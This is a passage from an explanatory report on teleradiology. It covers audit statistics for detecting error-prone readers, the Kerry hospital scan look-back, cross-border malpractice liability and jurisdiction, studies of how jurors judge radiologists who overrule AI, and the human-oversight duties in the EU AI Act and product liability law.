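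Reviewers' instructions also affect the disagreement rate. Telemedicine Clinic's second readers found possibly relevant disagreements in 4 per cent of reports, while external auditors found them in only 0 to 2 per cent of the reports they checked. Hetenyi and colleagues explain that the company tells its own reviewers to choose the more serious grade when in doubt, so that the first reader sees the change. This is sensible for patients, but it makes the company look worse than a rival whose reviewers choose the less serious grade when in doubt.

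A reviewer who sees the first report is also likely to be biased towards it. Someone who reads "no fracture" before looking at the images starts with an answer and needs a reason to change it. Disagreeing can also embarrass a colleague and create more work. At Telemedicine Clinic, for instance, a reviewer who makes a relevant change may start a discussion with two other people, while one who agrees is finished. RADPEER reviewers can also see the earlier report, as could the senior radiologists in the German study. None of these studies compared open reviews with blind ones, so they don't show how large the bias is. A blind second read would avoid it, but takes about as long as reading the scan from scratch.

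Schemes that depend on radiologists' cooperation also miss disagreements because radiologists skip some of the reviews. In the pilot study *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists never completed 24 per cent of their 2,241 assigned reviews. Some completed all of theirs, but one skipped 74 per cent. If radiologists tend to skip difficult or awkward cases, the results will make the work look better than it was. They may also score a friend more kindly, especially if they expect that friend to review them soon.

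Reported rates vary widely, probably in part for these reasons. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major discrepancy rates of only 0.13 to 0.23 per cent, depending on the shift and the type of scan. The German and Nottingham studies, in which a senior radiologist checked nearly every report, found rates of about 6 per cent. The definitions and patients differed, and one group of radiologists is unlikely to have been 25 to 45 times as accurate as another, so a hospital shouldn't choose between reading companies by comparing the rates they advertise.

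### How many reads does an audit need?

Suppose a hospital considers a serious-error rate of 1 per cent acceptable and wants to identify a reader whose true rate is 2 per cent. It will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm about a reader at 1 per cent (this is the two-sided significance level), and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reader at 2 per cent (this is the power). If *p*₀ is the acceptable rate and *p*₁ the rate it wants to detect, the usual approximation for the number of audited reads is:

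*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. With serious-error rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives (0.195 + 0.118)² ÷ 0.0001, or about 980 reads. Over that many reads, an acceptable reader would make about 10 serious errors and the worse reader about 20. The hospital would flag a reader at around 16 errors.

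If the hospital audits 5 per cent of a reader's work, it must wait until that person has read 19,600 cases. According to The Irish Times' *How problems addressed remains key to progress in health*, a consultant would rarely read more than 12,500 to 15,000 scans a year, so the audit would take at least 16 months. Telemedicine Clinic's 295 full-time and part-time radiologists handled 673,215 cases in 2021, or about 2,300 each. At that pace, the audit would take more than eight years.

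Meanwhile, the worse reader would make about 390 serious errors, roughly 200 more than an acceptable reader. The audit would still have a one in five chance of missing the problem.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise a serious error and never mistake a sound read for one. If they wrongly mark 2 per cent of sound reads as serious errors, the hospital needs about 2,600 audited reads instead of 980. A hospital that audits 5 per cent of its cases would need more than 50,000 cases to reach that number. Clearer definitions of a serious error could therefore help as much as more reviews.

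Small audits are much better at finding very bad readers than slightly weak ones. About 110 audited reads are enough to distinguish a 5 per cent error rate from a 1 per cent rate. An audit of 5 per cent of cases would reach that number after 2,200 cases, or about two months of a busy consultant's work. A hospital can reasonably use such an audit to look for very bad readers, but it shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that a reader is good.

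The simplest way to learn faster is to check more reads. A hospital that compares every preliminary read with the final read needs only 980 cases from each reader, though that is still a lot for one hospital. In the Nottingham study, 11 trainees read 993 scans, or about 90 each, which was too few to show whether one trainee made serious errors twice as often as another.

Each hospital also sees only a small part of a remote reader's work. The reading company can combine the hospitals' results, so it is best placed to identify a poor reader, but it loses money if it stops using one. Hospitals could instead share their results with each other or pay an independent auditor to combine them. They could also get some information without second reads, for example by planting scans with known errors or by tracking review times, as The Radiology Group did.

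### Forty-six thousand scans in Kerry

If a hospital doubts a radiologist's past work, it may order a look-back, in which other radiologists re-examine the person's old scans. University Hospital Kerry in Tralee, Ireland, did this for a locum consultant, a senior doctor on a temporary contract, who worked in the hospital's five-person department rather than remotely. The Irish Examiner's *Kerry scans controversy* reported that the locum had previously worked in Britain and Canada.

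The Irish Times' *Scan reading errors at Kerry hospital linked to four premature deaths* reports that a colleague's concerns about the radiologist's work led to an audit. The hospital put the radiologist on leave in late July 2017. After finding three serious cases, it ordered a review of all 46,234 CT scans, ultrasounds and chest X-rays the radiologist had read, from 26,754 patients. The health minister later told the Oireachtas (2021), Ireland's parliament, that the health service had informed the government in September 2017 and published the results in December 2018.

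According to RTÉ's *Kerry scans review finds 11 cancer diagnoses were delayed*, the reviewers either agreed with the original report or found only a minor abnormality in 44,831 scans. In another 1,298, they saw something unreported that was unlikely to matter but might justify a new scan. The remaining 105 had an unreported finding that was potentially serious. The hospital recalled 422 patients for repeat scans, and 59 of them needed further care.

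Eleven patients had received late cancer diagnoses, with delays of two days to 76 weeks. Four had died by the time the report came out, and the hospital's clinical director saw a "strong likelihood" that they had died prematurely. The report did not attribute the harm solely to the radiologist. The Irish Times reported that the radiologist was reading more than 3,000 scans a month, well over twice the usual maximum for a consultant, although the head of the review said colleagues had similar workloads.

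The overall discrepancy rate would not have revealed the problem, and a manager who saw only that figure might well have renewed the contract. The reviewers had no significant disagreement with 97 per cent of the reports, which looks better than the roughly 94 per cent in the German and Nottingham studies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those studies covered only CT and MRI scans, while many of the Kerry scans were chest X-rays and ultrasounds.

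A routine audit could easily have missed the harm as well. A random 5 per cent sample would have contained about 2,300 of the Kerry scans, including only about five of the 105 that raised serious concern. If each of the 11 cancer patients had one misread scan, there was a 57 per cent chance that the sample would have included none of those scans. RTÉ reported that six outside radiologists working on the look-back had still not identified any major missed cases after re-examining close to 18,000 scans.

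The full look-back found only three of the 11 delayed diagnoses. The others were found when patients returned to the hospital or through separate reviews. One patient's lung cancer, for example, went undetected for 51 weeks until a family doctor ordered another X-ray. The review recommended that the hospital improve its incident reporting to record cases where a patient's eventual diagnosis differs from the radiologist's report.

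HSE's *Review of Chest X-Rays and CT Scans at Louth Meath Hospitals* describes an earlier Irish look-back, from 2008, which also concerned a locum consultant and began after missed lung cancers. In both cases the radiologist and the patients were connected to the same local hospitals, so the people treating a patient had some chance of noticing that an old report was wrong and knowing whom to tell. A company in another country learns about the patient who comes back 51 weeks later only if the hospital traces the original report and tells it.

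## Who is liable when a remote reader gets it wrong?

When a remote reader makes a mistake, the patient is usually most likely to get compensation from the hospital, the reading company or a local radiologist. To get money from the reader personally, the patient must find out who read the scan, persuade a court to hear the case, prove negligence under whichever law applies, and collect in a country that may not enforce the judgment.

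Suppose the radiologist in Bengaluru reads an overnight neck scan for the Michigan hospital and misses a fracture. The treating doctor removes the patient's neck brace. A local radiologist notices the fracture the next morning, but by then the patient is paralysed.

### Finding someone to sue

The patient has probably never heard of the reader. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, federal law gives American patients a right to their medical records, which should show which doctor did what. Patients can identify the reader this way only if the records are accurate, but The Radiology Group put its chief executive's name on work that a radiologist in Britain had done.

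American patients often respond to this uncertainty by suing everyone involved. The defendants in *GCXH v Munson Healthcare* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2026) include five organisations and four individuals. The parents of a 14-month-old had taken the child to Munson's emergency department for a CT scan. A paediatric radiologist in California read the scan for a company under contract to the hospital.

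The appeal was about whether the hospital could be liable for a radiologist it didn't employ. Under the doctrine of ostensible agency, a hospital can be liable if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for it and the hospital did nothing to correct that belief. According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *GCXH v. Munson Healthcare* (2026), the mother had assumed everyone involved in the scan was a hospital employee. The hospital pointed to its contract with the reading company, but there was no evidence the parents knew about it. The hospital also argued that the parents had to have dealt with the radiologist in person, but the judges found no binding authority for that. They sent the case back to the trial court, which still has to decide whether the radiologist was the hospital's ostensible agent.

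A hospital in Michigan might protect itself by telling patients clearly that an outside company reads its scans. That would help less in Washington State, where González (2024), in *Estate of Essex v. Grant County Pub. Hosp. Dist. No. 1*, held that state regulations give hospitals with emergency departments a "nondelegable" duty. Such a hospital can pay contractors to do the work, but it remains liable if they do it negligently.

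Cindy Essex went to the emergency room in severe pain from necrotising fasciitis, an aggressive soft-tissue infection, and died within 24 hours. A doctor at a second hospital saw changes on her original CT scan that the first hospital's radiologist, a contractor, had not reported. The consent form Essex's mother signed warned that doctors might be independent contractors, but under the ruling the hospital could still be liable. The reasoning does not depend on where the radiologist was. The ruling also allows the family to argue that the hospital was itself negligent in how it trained and supervised its nurses.

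The reading company is the next obvious defendant, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. A company that uses contractors can dispute its liability, but a patient may still argue that the company controlled the work.

A local radiologist who signs the final report is liable for his or her own mistakes. In our example, the local radiologist found the fracture, so the patient has little basis for a complaint against that radiologist. That would change if the radiologist had signed the Bengaluru report without opening the images. The American College of Radiology's ethics committee, which Van Moore and colleagues consulted, considers it unethical to sign a report in a way that falsely suggests the signer interpreted the scan.

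### A verdict against a reader in Thailand

One American case closely resembles this example. In May 2018 David Bochenek, 74, fell down the stairs at his daughter's home in Georgia and arrived at Gwinnett Medical Center wearing a neck brace. Thomas Bryce, an American board-certified radiologist living in Thailand, did the preliminary read for Quality Nighthawk Teleradiology Group, a California company. He reportedly called the spine scan "completely normal for a 74-year-old", according to Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice*. The emergency doctor removed the brace, and Bochenek lost the use of all four limbs. He died in January 2021. A jury later awarded his family $15.5 million.

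The evidence that seems to have mattered most was the hospital radiologist's final report, which noted widened discs and possible fractures, and an audit showing that Bryce had read two of the CT scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyers contrasted this with a New Zealand study in which the average radiologist took more than 15 minutes over the same two kinds of scan. Five minutes is short but possible, unlike the 16-second approval at The Radiology Group, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it might appear. The defence replied that the hospital radiologist already knew about the paralysis when he wrote the final report, which is a fair point about hindsight.

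The patient's location also determined how much the family had to prove. In Georgia, patients who sue doctors over emergency care must prove gross negligence instead of ordinary carelessness. Carey reports in *Teleradiology misread lawsuit results in over $15M jury award* that earlier case law applied this standard only to doctors in the emergency department, but a 2024 appeal ruling extended it to those working elsewhere. The family's lawyers used the ruling to frame their case, but in general it should help remote readers by giving them the same protection as doctors at the bedside. The company hired appeal lawyers after the verdict.

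The family didn't need to chase Bryce in Thailand, because they could sue an American company in an American court.

### Getting a court to hear the case

If the patient does sue the reader, the court needs personal jurisdiction, the power to make a binding decision against that defendant. A court in the defendant's home state has it. A court in another state has it only if that state's "long-arm" statute covers the defendant's conduct and the defendant has enough deliberate contact with the state ("minimum contacts") for a lawsuit there to be fair under the US Constitution.

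In *Barney v. Peters* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia applied these conditions to Gregory Peters, a radiologist in Omaha, Nebraska. In September 2018, Peters read Soncera Barney's neck CT for an army hospital in Georgia. Barney later learned that she had cancer, and she and her husband alleged that Peters had missed a lesion on her collarbone. Peters asked the court to dismiss the claims against him. He had never spoken to Barney or her doctors, and said he hadn't known that the scan came from Georgia.

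The judge refused, for the following reasons:

1. Peters had applied for a Georgia licence and stated that he intended to practise there.
2. He had obtained privileges at the hospital, whose name appeared twice on the image.
3. He had read 289 scans from that hospital in less than six months, and his monthly reports from the reading company listed the Georgia facilities.
4. The claim arose directly from this work, and Georgia has a strong interest in protecting its residents from negligent care.

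His employer had arranged the licence and the software, but the judge still counted the contacts as his own.

A Connecticut court reached the same result in 2009 in *Cotnoir v. Saint Francis Hospital and Medical Center* (published on FindLaw). Bolivia Davis, a Maryland radiologist, allegedly misread an evening head scan as negative. A Connecticut radiologist then allegedly made the same mistake, and the patient died of a ruptured aneurysm about three weeks later. Davis had read roughly 1,224 scans of Connecticut patients. Judge Peck thought it would be "counterintuitive" if Davis needed a Connecticut licence for this work but could not foresee being sued there.

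The hospital in that case opposed Davis's attempt to leave the lawsuit. It argued that it had paid an outside company for evening reads on the understanding that the company would take responsibility for them, and that the hospital would face more liability if the company and Davis were dismissed. Hospitals therefore have their own reasons to want local courts to have jurisdiction over remote readers.

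Both courts treated the licence as strong evidence for jurisdiction, which is a practical benefit of the destination-country rule. They decided only where the cases could proceed, not whether the radiologist was negligent.

Occasional advice to another doctor is harder to classify. In a 2024 Illinois case described by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, Missouri doctors had advised by phone on how to stabilise a patient before a transfer. The court held that Illinois had no jurisdiction over them, partly because it didn't want to discourage doctors from sharing expertise. But Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota Doctors Face Medical Malpractice Suit in Minnesota* (2024) reports that a Minnesota appeal court required two North Dakota doctors to defend a lawsuit over a patient they had consulted on remotely. A radiologist who reads scans under a continuing contract is much easier to bring to court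 than someone who answers one phone call.

The radiologist in Bengaluru holds a Michigan licence and privileges at the hospital, so a Michigan court could probably hear a claim against her. She could argue that defending a case from India is a heavier burden than defending one from Nebraska. The patient would also have to deliver the court papers through the Indian authorities under the Hague Service Convention, which can be slow.

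For defendants who live in the EU, the Brussels I bis regulation decides which member state's courts can hear a civil claim. By default, claimants sue where the defendant lives. For negligence and similar wrongs, they may instead sue where the harmful event occurred, and the EU's Court of Justice has long held that this can mean the place of either the act or the damage. If a radiologist in Munich misreads a scan from Vienna and the patient is injured in Vienna, the patient can therefore sue in Germany or Austria. A patient with a consumer contract can usually sue at home if the company directed its business at the patient's country, as DrSmile did with Austria. If the defendant lives outside the EU, the court mostly applies its own country's rules on jurisdiction.

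### Whose standard of care applies?

American courts usually apply the law of the state where the patient was injured, though their methods for choosing a law differ. That is why a court applied Georgia's rule on emergency care to a reader in Thailand.

The EU has a similar rule. Under a regulation called Rome II, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs the claim, including the amount of compensation. There are exceptions if the patient and the defendant live in the same country, or if the case is clearly more closely connected with another country. Where appropriate, the court must also take into account the safety and conduct rules in force where the defendant acted.

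Under DrSmile, the Munich radiologist probably follows German professional rules. But if a patient in Vienna is injured, Austrian law would normally decide whether the radiologist owes compensation. German professional rules and Austrian liability law can both apply because the directive on cross-border healthcare doesn't change the rules on which courts hear a case or which country's law governs it. The radiologist might object that the E-Commerce Directive protects online providers from liability rules stricter than those in their home country, an argument DrSmile doesn't settle.

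The Irish case of Ruth Morrissey is probably the best example of a court ruling on the work of expert readers in another country, although it concerned cervical smears, not scans. Laboratories reported her smears as clear in 2009 and 2012, and doctors found cervical cancer in 2014. The Journal's *HSE and two laboratories lose Supreme Court appeal against Ruth Morrissey* reports that Quest Diagnostics examined the 2009 slide in Michigan, while Medlab Pathology's laboratory in Dublin handled the 2012 slide. She sued both companies in Ireland, along with the Health Service Executive (HSE), which ran the country's screening programme.

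The Irish Supreme Court applied the ordinary Irish test of medical negligence, under which a professional is negligent if no competent professional, acting with ordinary care, would have done the same. Hayes Solicitors' *‘Dunne’ principles remain the appropriate legal test for medical negligence in Ireland* explains that the profession sets the standard and the court determines from the evidence what that standard is. All the relevant witnesses agreed that a screener should not report a slide as clear while in any doubt about it. According to Irish Legal News' *HSE and labs’ appeal dismissed in Ruth Morrissey cervical smear case*, the court relied partly on evidence of practice in the UK.

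This standard is strict, but it doesn't make every missed abnormality negligent. The trial judge found Medlab negligent for failing to check that its sample was adequate. He found it unproven that Medlab's screener was negligent in missing suspicious cells on the same slide, because competent screeners can disagree. A radiologist could make the same argument about a discrepancy found in a later audit.

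### Collecting the money

A judgment from one EU country can be enforced in the others without a new lawsuit or a preliminary court order, though the defendant can object on limited grounds. The Vienna patient can therefore ask the German authorities to enforce an Austrian judgment.

Indian courts do not enforce American judgments directly. Section 44A of India's Code of Civil Procedure lets district courts enforce judgments from the higher courts of listed countries, which include Britain but not the United States. The Michigan patient would have to bring a new lawsuit in India based on the American judgment, generally within three years.

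Section 13 of the same code normally makes a foreign judgment conclusive, so the patient shouldn't have to prove the missed fracture again. But it makes exceptions for fraud, unfair proceedings, cases not decided on their merits, and foreign courts that lacked jurisdiction. Indian courts apply their own test of jurisdiction, traditionally asking whether the defendant lived in the foreign country, took part in the case voluntarily or agreed in advance to that court. An American judge may accept a Michigan licence as grounds for jurisdiction, but the licence isn't obviously an agreement to be sued in Michigan. If the radiologist ignored the lawsuit and lost by default, she could also argue that the court never decided the merits.

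A hospital can reduce this risk by having the reader agree in writing to the jurisdiction of its local courts. Van Moore and colleagues recommended that the contract also cover the reader's participation in malpractice cases.

Insurance is more useful than a judgment against an individual, provided that a policy covering work done in India, for example, doesn't exclude claims brought in American courts. In the mid-2000s, Van Moore and colleagues found that some doctors had obtained cover for overseas reads from their existing insurers, from Lloyd's of London or from groups that insure their own members. Other insurers refused to cover them or limited the cover. One in Boston said it might require the doctor to repay it for any liability connected with teleradiology, which defeats much of the purpose of insurance. The market may have changed since then, but the task force still seems right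 that the hospital should get the insurer's written confirmation that it covers the exact arrangement and accepts claims in American courts.

The EU directive on cross-border healthcare requires each member state to have a system of liability insurance, or something comparable, for treatment provided on its territory. For the radiologist in Munich, the responsible state is Germany, even when all the patients are Austrian.

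In the Morrissey case, the patient did not have to collect damages abroad. The High Court awarded about €2.15 million against all three defendants, and the Supreme Court upheld most of the award in 2020. The HSE was not liable for the laboratories as an employer would be, but it owed a non-delegable duty to the women it screened, similar to the Washington hospital's duty to emergency patients. The Irish Times' *People screening for cancer should not be ‘frightened of the courts’* reported that the trial judge had allowed the HSE to recover all but €10,000 from the laboratories. That €10,000 was for the HSE's own failure to tell Morrissey about an audit of her smears. An arrangement like this is much better for patients, because the public body pays them and has to recover the money from a company abroad itself.

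### Why there are so few cases about readers abroad

Few reported malpractice decisions involve a radiologist who read the scan in another country. This doesn't show that such readers rarely make mistakes, because most malpractice cases settle privately, and a patient who can recover in full from a local hospital has little reason to add a defendant in India. Even when a court publishes a ruling, it may withhold the commercial details. The judge in *Barney v. Peters* kept Peters's contract with the reading company under seal and removed references to it from the public order.

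Insurers reported few claims to Van Moore and colleagues, but this is also weak evidence of safety, because some of those insurers avoided covering teleradiology.

Disputes between hospitals and reading companies may go to arbitration, which is private and may produce no public judgment. One dispute became public only because the loser resisted payment. Radiology Business' *Teleradiology firm must pay $715K judgment to overseas outsourced imaging group* reports that an arbitrator ordered The Radiology Group to pay Univabs, an Indian reading company, for breach of contract in a dispute over fees and alleged conflicts of interest. A federal judge in Georgia confirmed that The Radiology Group owed $620,840 plus $94,422 in interest, and the company said it would appeal. An injured patient normally isn't a party to such a contract, so its arbitration clause shouldn't stop the patient from suing,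 but the public may not learn how the companies divide the cost afterwards.

The Radiology Group's fraud settlement left a similar gap, because it repaid the government without establishing whether any patient had been misdiagnosed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that regulators tend to keep allegations secret while they build a case, and that the Joint Commission's website still listed the company with its "Gold Seal of Approval". A patient who suspected a mistake would have had to get the records, find an expert to reread the scan, and bring a separate claim. For many such claims, the filing deadline would probably have passed by the time the settlement became public.

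### What jurors make of a radiologist who overrules an AI

An AI tool's findings can also be used as evidence. If software flagged the fracture and the radiologist in Bengaluru dismissed the alert, the patient's lawyer could show the jury both the alert and its dismissal.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who is sued for missing an abnormality, in a randomised study in NEJM AI (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. In the study, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

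| What participants read | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI, by almost 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case compared with no AI. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave no clear protection unless participants also learned how rarely it missed anything. Perhaps they then inferred that the bleed was hard to see. Telling participants that half the alerts were false removed the effect of overruling the AI in the brain-bleed case, but made much less difference in the cancer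 case.

Bernstein suggested in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often assume AI gets everything right. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to show the jury the AI's error rates, but someone must already have measured them on similar scans.

The same group published a follow-up in Nature Health in March 2026, with 282 participants and another missed brain bleed (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist form an independent opinion, so it may be good practice as well as a good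 defence. But it takes longer, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether it reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

These participants read short descriptions. They didn't hear opposing experts or argue with eleven other jurors, so the percentages aren't reliable forecasts of real verdicts. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

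The results may also depend on who decides the case. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. On average, the German doctors rated accepting it 6.03 out of 7 and rejecting it 5.31, while the Americans gave ratings of 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings.

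The German doctors were therefore no more forgiving than American laypeople of a doctor who rejected an AI's standard advice, at least relative to one who accepted it. But reading an image differs from choosing a dose, because there may be no standard answer to compare with the AI's.

In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. To protect themselves, they might accept alerts they believe are false. Baird told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. Accepting such alerts would also undermine the purpose of oversight, since an overseer is useful only if willing to overrule the system.

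### Suing the company that made the software

The patient may also have a claim against the software's maker, and such claims will soon be easier to bring in the EU. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

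Under product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI and software that runs in the cloud. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the 1985 rules did. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale, through updates or learning that they control, or because they failed to supply a necessary security update.

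Proof is the harder part for patients, who can't see how an AI system works. The directive helps in three ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
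- If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume it.

The company can rebut these presumptions. A missed fracture alone wouldn't prove a defect, because a system that wrongly clears one scan in a hundred may still be as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

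The directive also prevents a software maker from reducing what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. If a defective system misses the fracture and a careless radiologist signs the report, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the radiologist under national law. A human overseer therefore doesn't protect the maker from the patient's claim, although a good one might prevent the injury.

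Patients will often find it easier to sue over foreign software than over a foreign radiologist's mistake. If the software's maker is outside the EU, they can also sue its importer or authorised representative inside it. The directive offers no such option for a radiologist's interpretation, because that is a service and not a product. It may also not cover a company in Bengaluru that runs the AI on its own computers and sends a Vienna hospital only the finished report, since the company could argue that it never supplied the software in the EU. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to prove negligence, and would again do best to start with the hospital.

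## What competence does AI law demand of human overseers?

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to appoint competent overseers, but it doesn't define competence and leaves each organisation to judge it. Overseers need no special licence or examination, and the Act lets them work from any country. The requirement isn't in force yet.

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two main situations. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Software that interprets scans usually counts as a medical device, so Annex I covers it.

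Lawmakers postponed the duties for both groups in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Annex III duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the amending regulation took effect.

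A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Appointing an overseer is one of the duties that follow from the classification.

### What an overseer must be able to do

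Suppose the Austrian lender in the earlier example, which pays a company in Lisbon to oversee its AI, uses that AI to score loan applicants. The Act calls the software's maker the provider. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The people in Lisbon are the overseers, and the Act places no duties on them personally.

Article 14 is mostly about how the provider designs the system. Paragraph 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

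1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

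A provider can build a stop button and an inspector can test it, but awareness of automation bias is much harder to supply. The provider can warn overseers, but a person can know about the bias and still give in to it at the end of a long shift. The provider also doesn't hire the overseers in Lisbon and may never meet them, so it can make good oversight possible but can't ensure it.

The lender, as the deployer, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(2), in the European Commission's *Article 26*). Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the Digital Omnibus left the duty in Article 26(2) unchanged.

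The lender is like a hospital that must credential its radiologists without a state licence or specialist board to rely on. It could reasonably look for experience in credit decisions, knowledge of discrimination law or training on the particular software, but it could also decide that a two-hour online course was enough. Authority is a little easier to judge, because it depends on whether the overseers can reverse a refusal. If they need permission from a manager in Vienna each time, they probably lack the authority the Act requires.

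Article 26 also requires the lender to monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a serious enough risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. The logging duty could be valuable, since logs helped to convict Reddy, the Georgia radiologist who signed reports without opening the scans. But six months is short. In the Kerry look-back, one cancer diagnosis came 76 weeks late, and a deployer that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the relevant one by then.

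### The two-person check

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that compare faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people, so an investigator could at least find out who approved a match.

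The check resembles double reading in radiology, and its value depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 10 of every 100 false matches. Both would confirm only about one of the 100 if their mistakes were unrelated, but they might confirm the same 10 if the same lookalikes fooled them both, and then the second person would add nothing. The word "separately" suggests independent judgements, but the article doesn't explicitly stop the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

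A second overseer can also make the first less careful. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. They recommended clearer roles.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people with the most to lose may get only one check.

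### What the amended duty on AI literacy adds

Article 4 covers many more people than Article 14, because it applies to any AI system and not only to high-risk ones. It concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The duty has applied since February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus has since weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together:

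| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, to their best extent | Take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy |
| Must each person reach a set level? | The Act gave no definition of "sufficient" | No, the Act now rules this out expressly |
| Who is covered | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same people |

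The amendment may change less in practice than its wording suggests. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers published before the amendment, already told organisations that they needed no certificates and had no duty to measure what employees knew. But it also said that asking staff to read the instructions was often inadequate, and that a human reviewer needs skills suited to the particular system.

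*AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also says that the new text of the article requires no standardised training, outside certification or routine advance checks by the authorities. It adds that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. An organisation with poorly trained overseers might therefore learn how much training the law expected only when a court considers an accident.

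Interface, a think tank, found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 requires.

Article 26(2) will matter more than Article 4 for the people in Lisbon, because it will require the lender to choose people who already have the necessary competence, while Article 4 only requires it to support their learning. Until December 2027, however, Article 4 is the only one of the two that applies to credit-scoring systems.

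### When the overseer or the system is outside the EU

The lender could move the work from Lisbon to Bengaluru without changing its duties under the Act. Because it is established in the EU, it would have to appoint competent people wherever they worked. EU data protection law might restrict it from sending applicants' details to India, but that restriction would apply regardless of the overseer's competence.

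Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A recital gives the example of an EU company that contracts work out to a foreign company, which runs a high-risk system abroad and sends back the results. Lawmakers included such cases to stop companies from avoiding the Act by moving their computers abroad.

If a company in Bengaluru runs scan-reading AI and sends a hospital in Vienna only the finished report, it may escape the new Product Liability Directive. The AI Act would still apply because the hospital uses the AI's output in the EU. The company would be a deployer and would need competent overseers of its own. It might argue that the hospital uses a radiologist's report and not the AI's output, especially if the radiologist rewrote most of the AI's draft, but that argument seems weak if the radiologist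 signed the draft unchanged.

Article 2 is therefore a destination-country rule for the AI system and its deployer. It differs from the American licensing rule for radiologists because an individual overseer in Bengaluru holds no licence that an EU authority could withdraw. The authority would have to act against the company, which may have no office or assets in Europe. The authority could more easily put pressure on the hospital.

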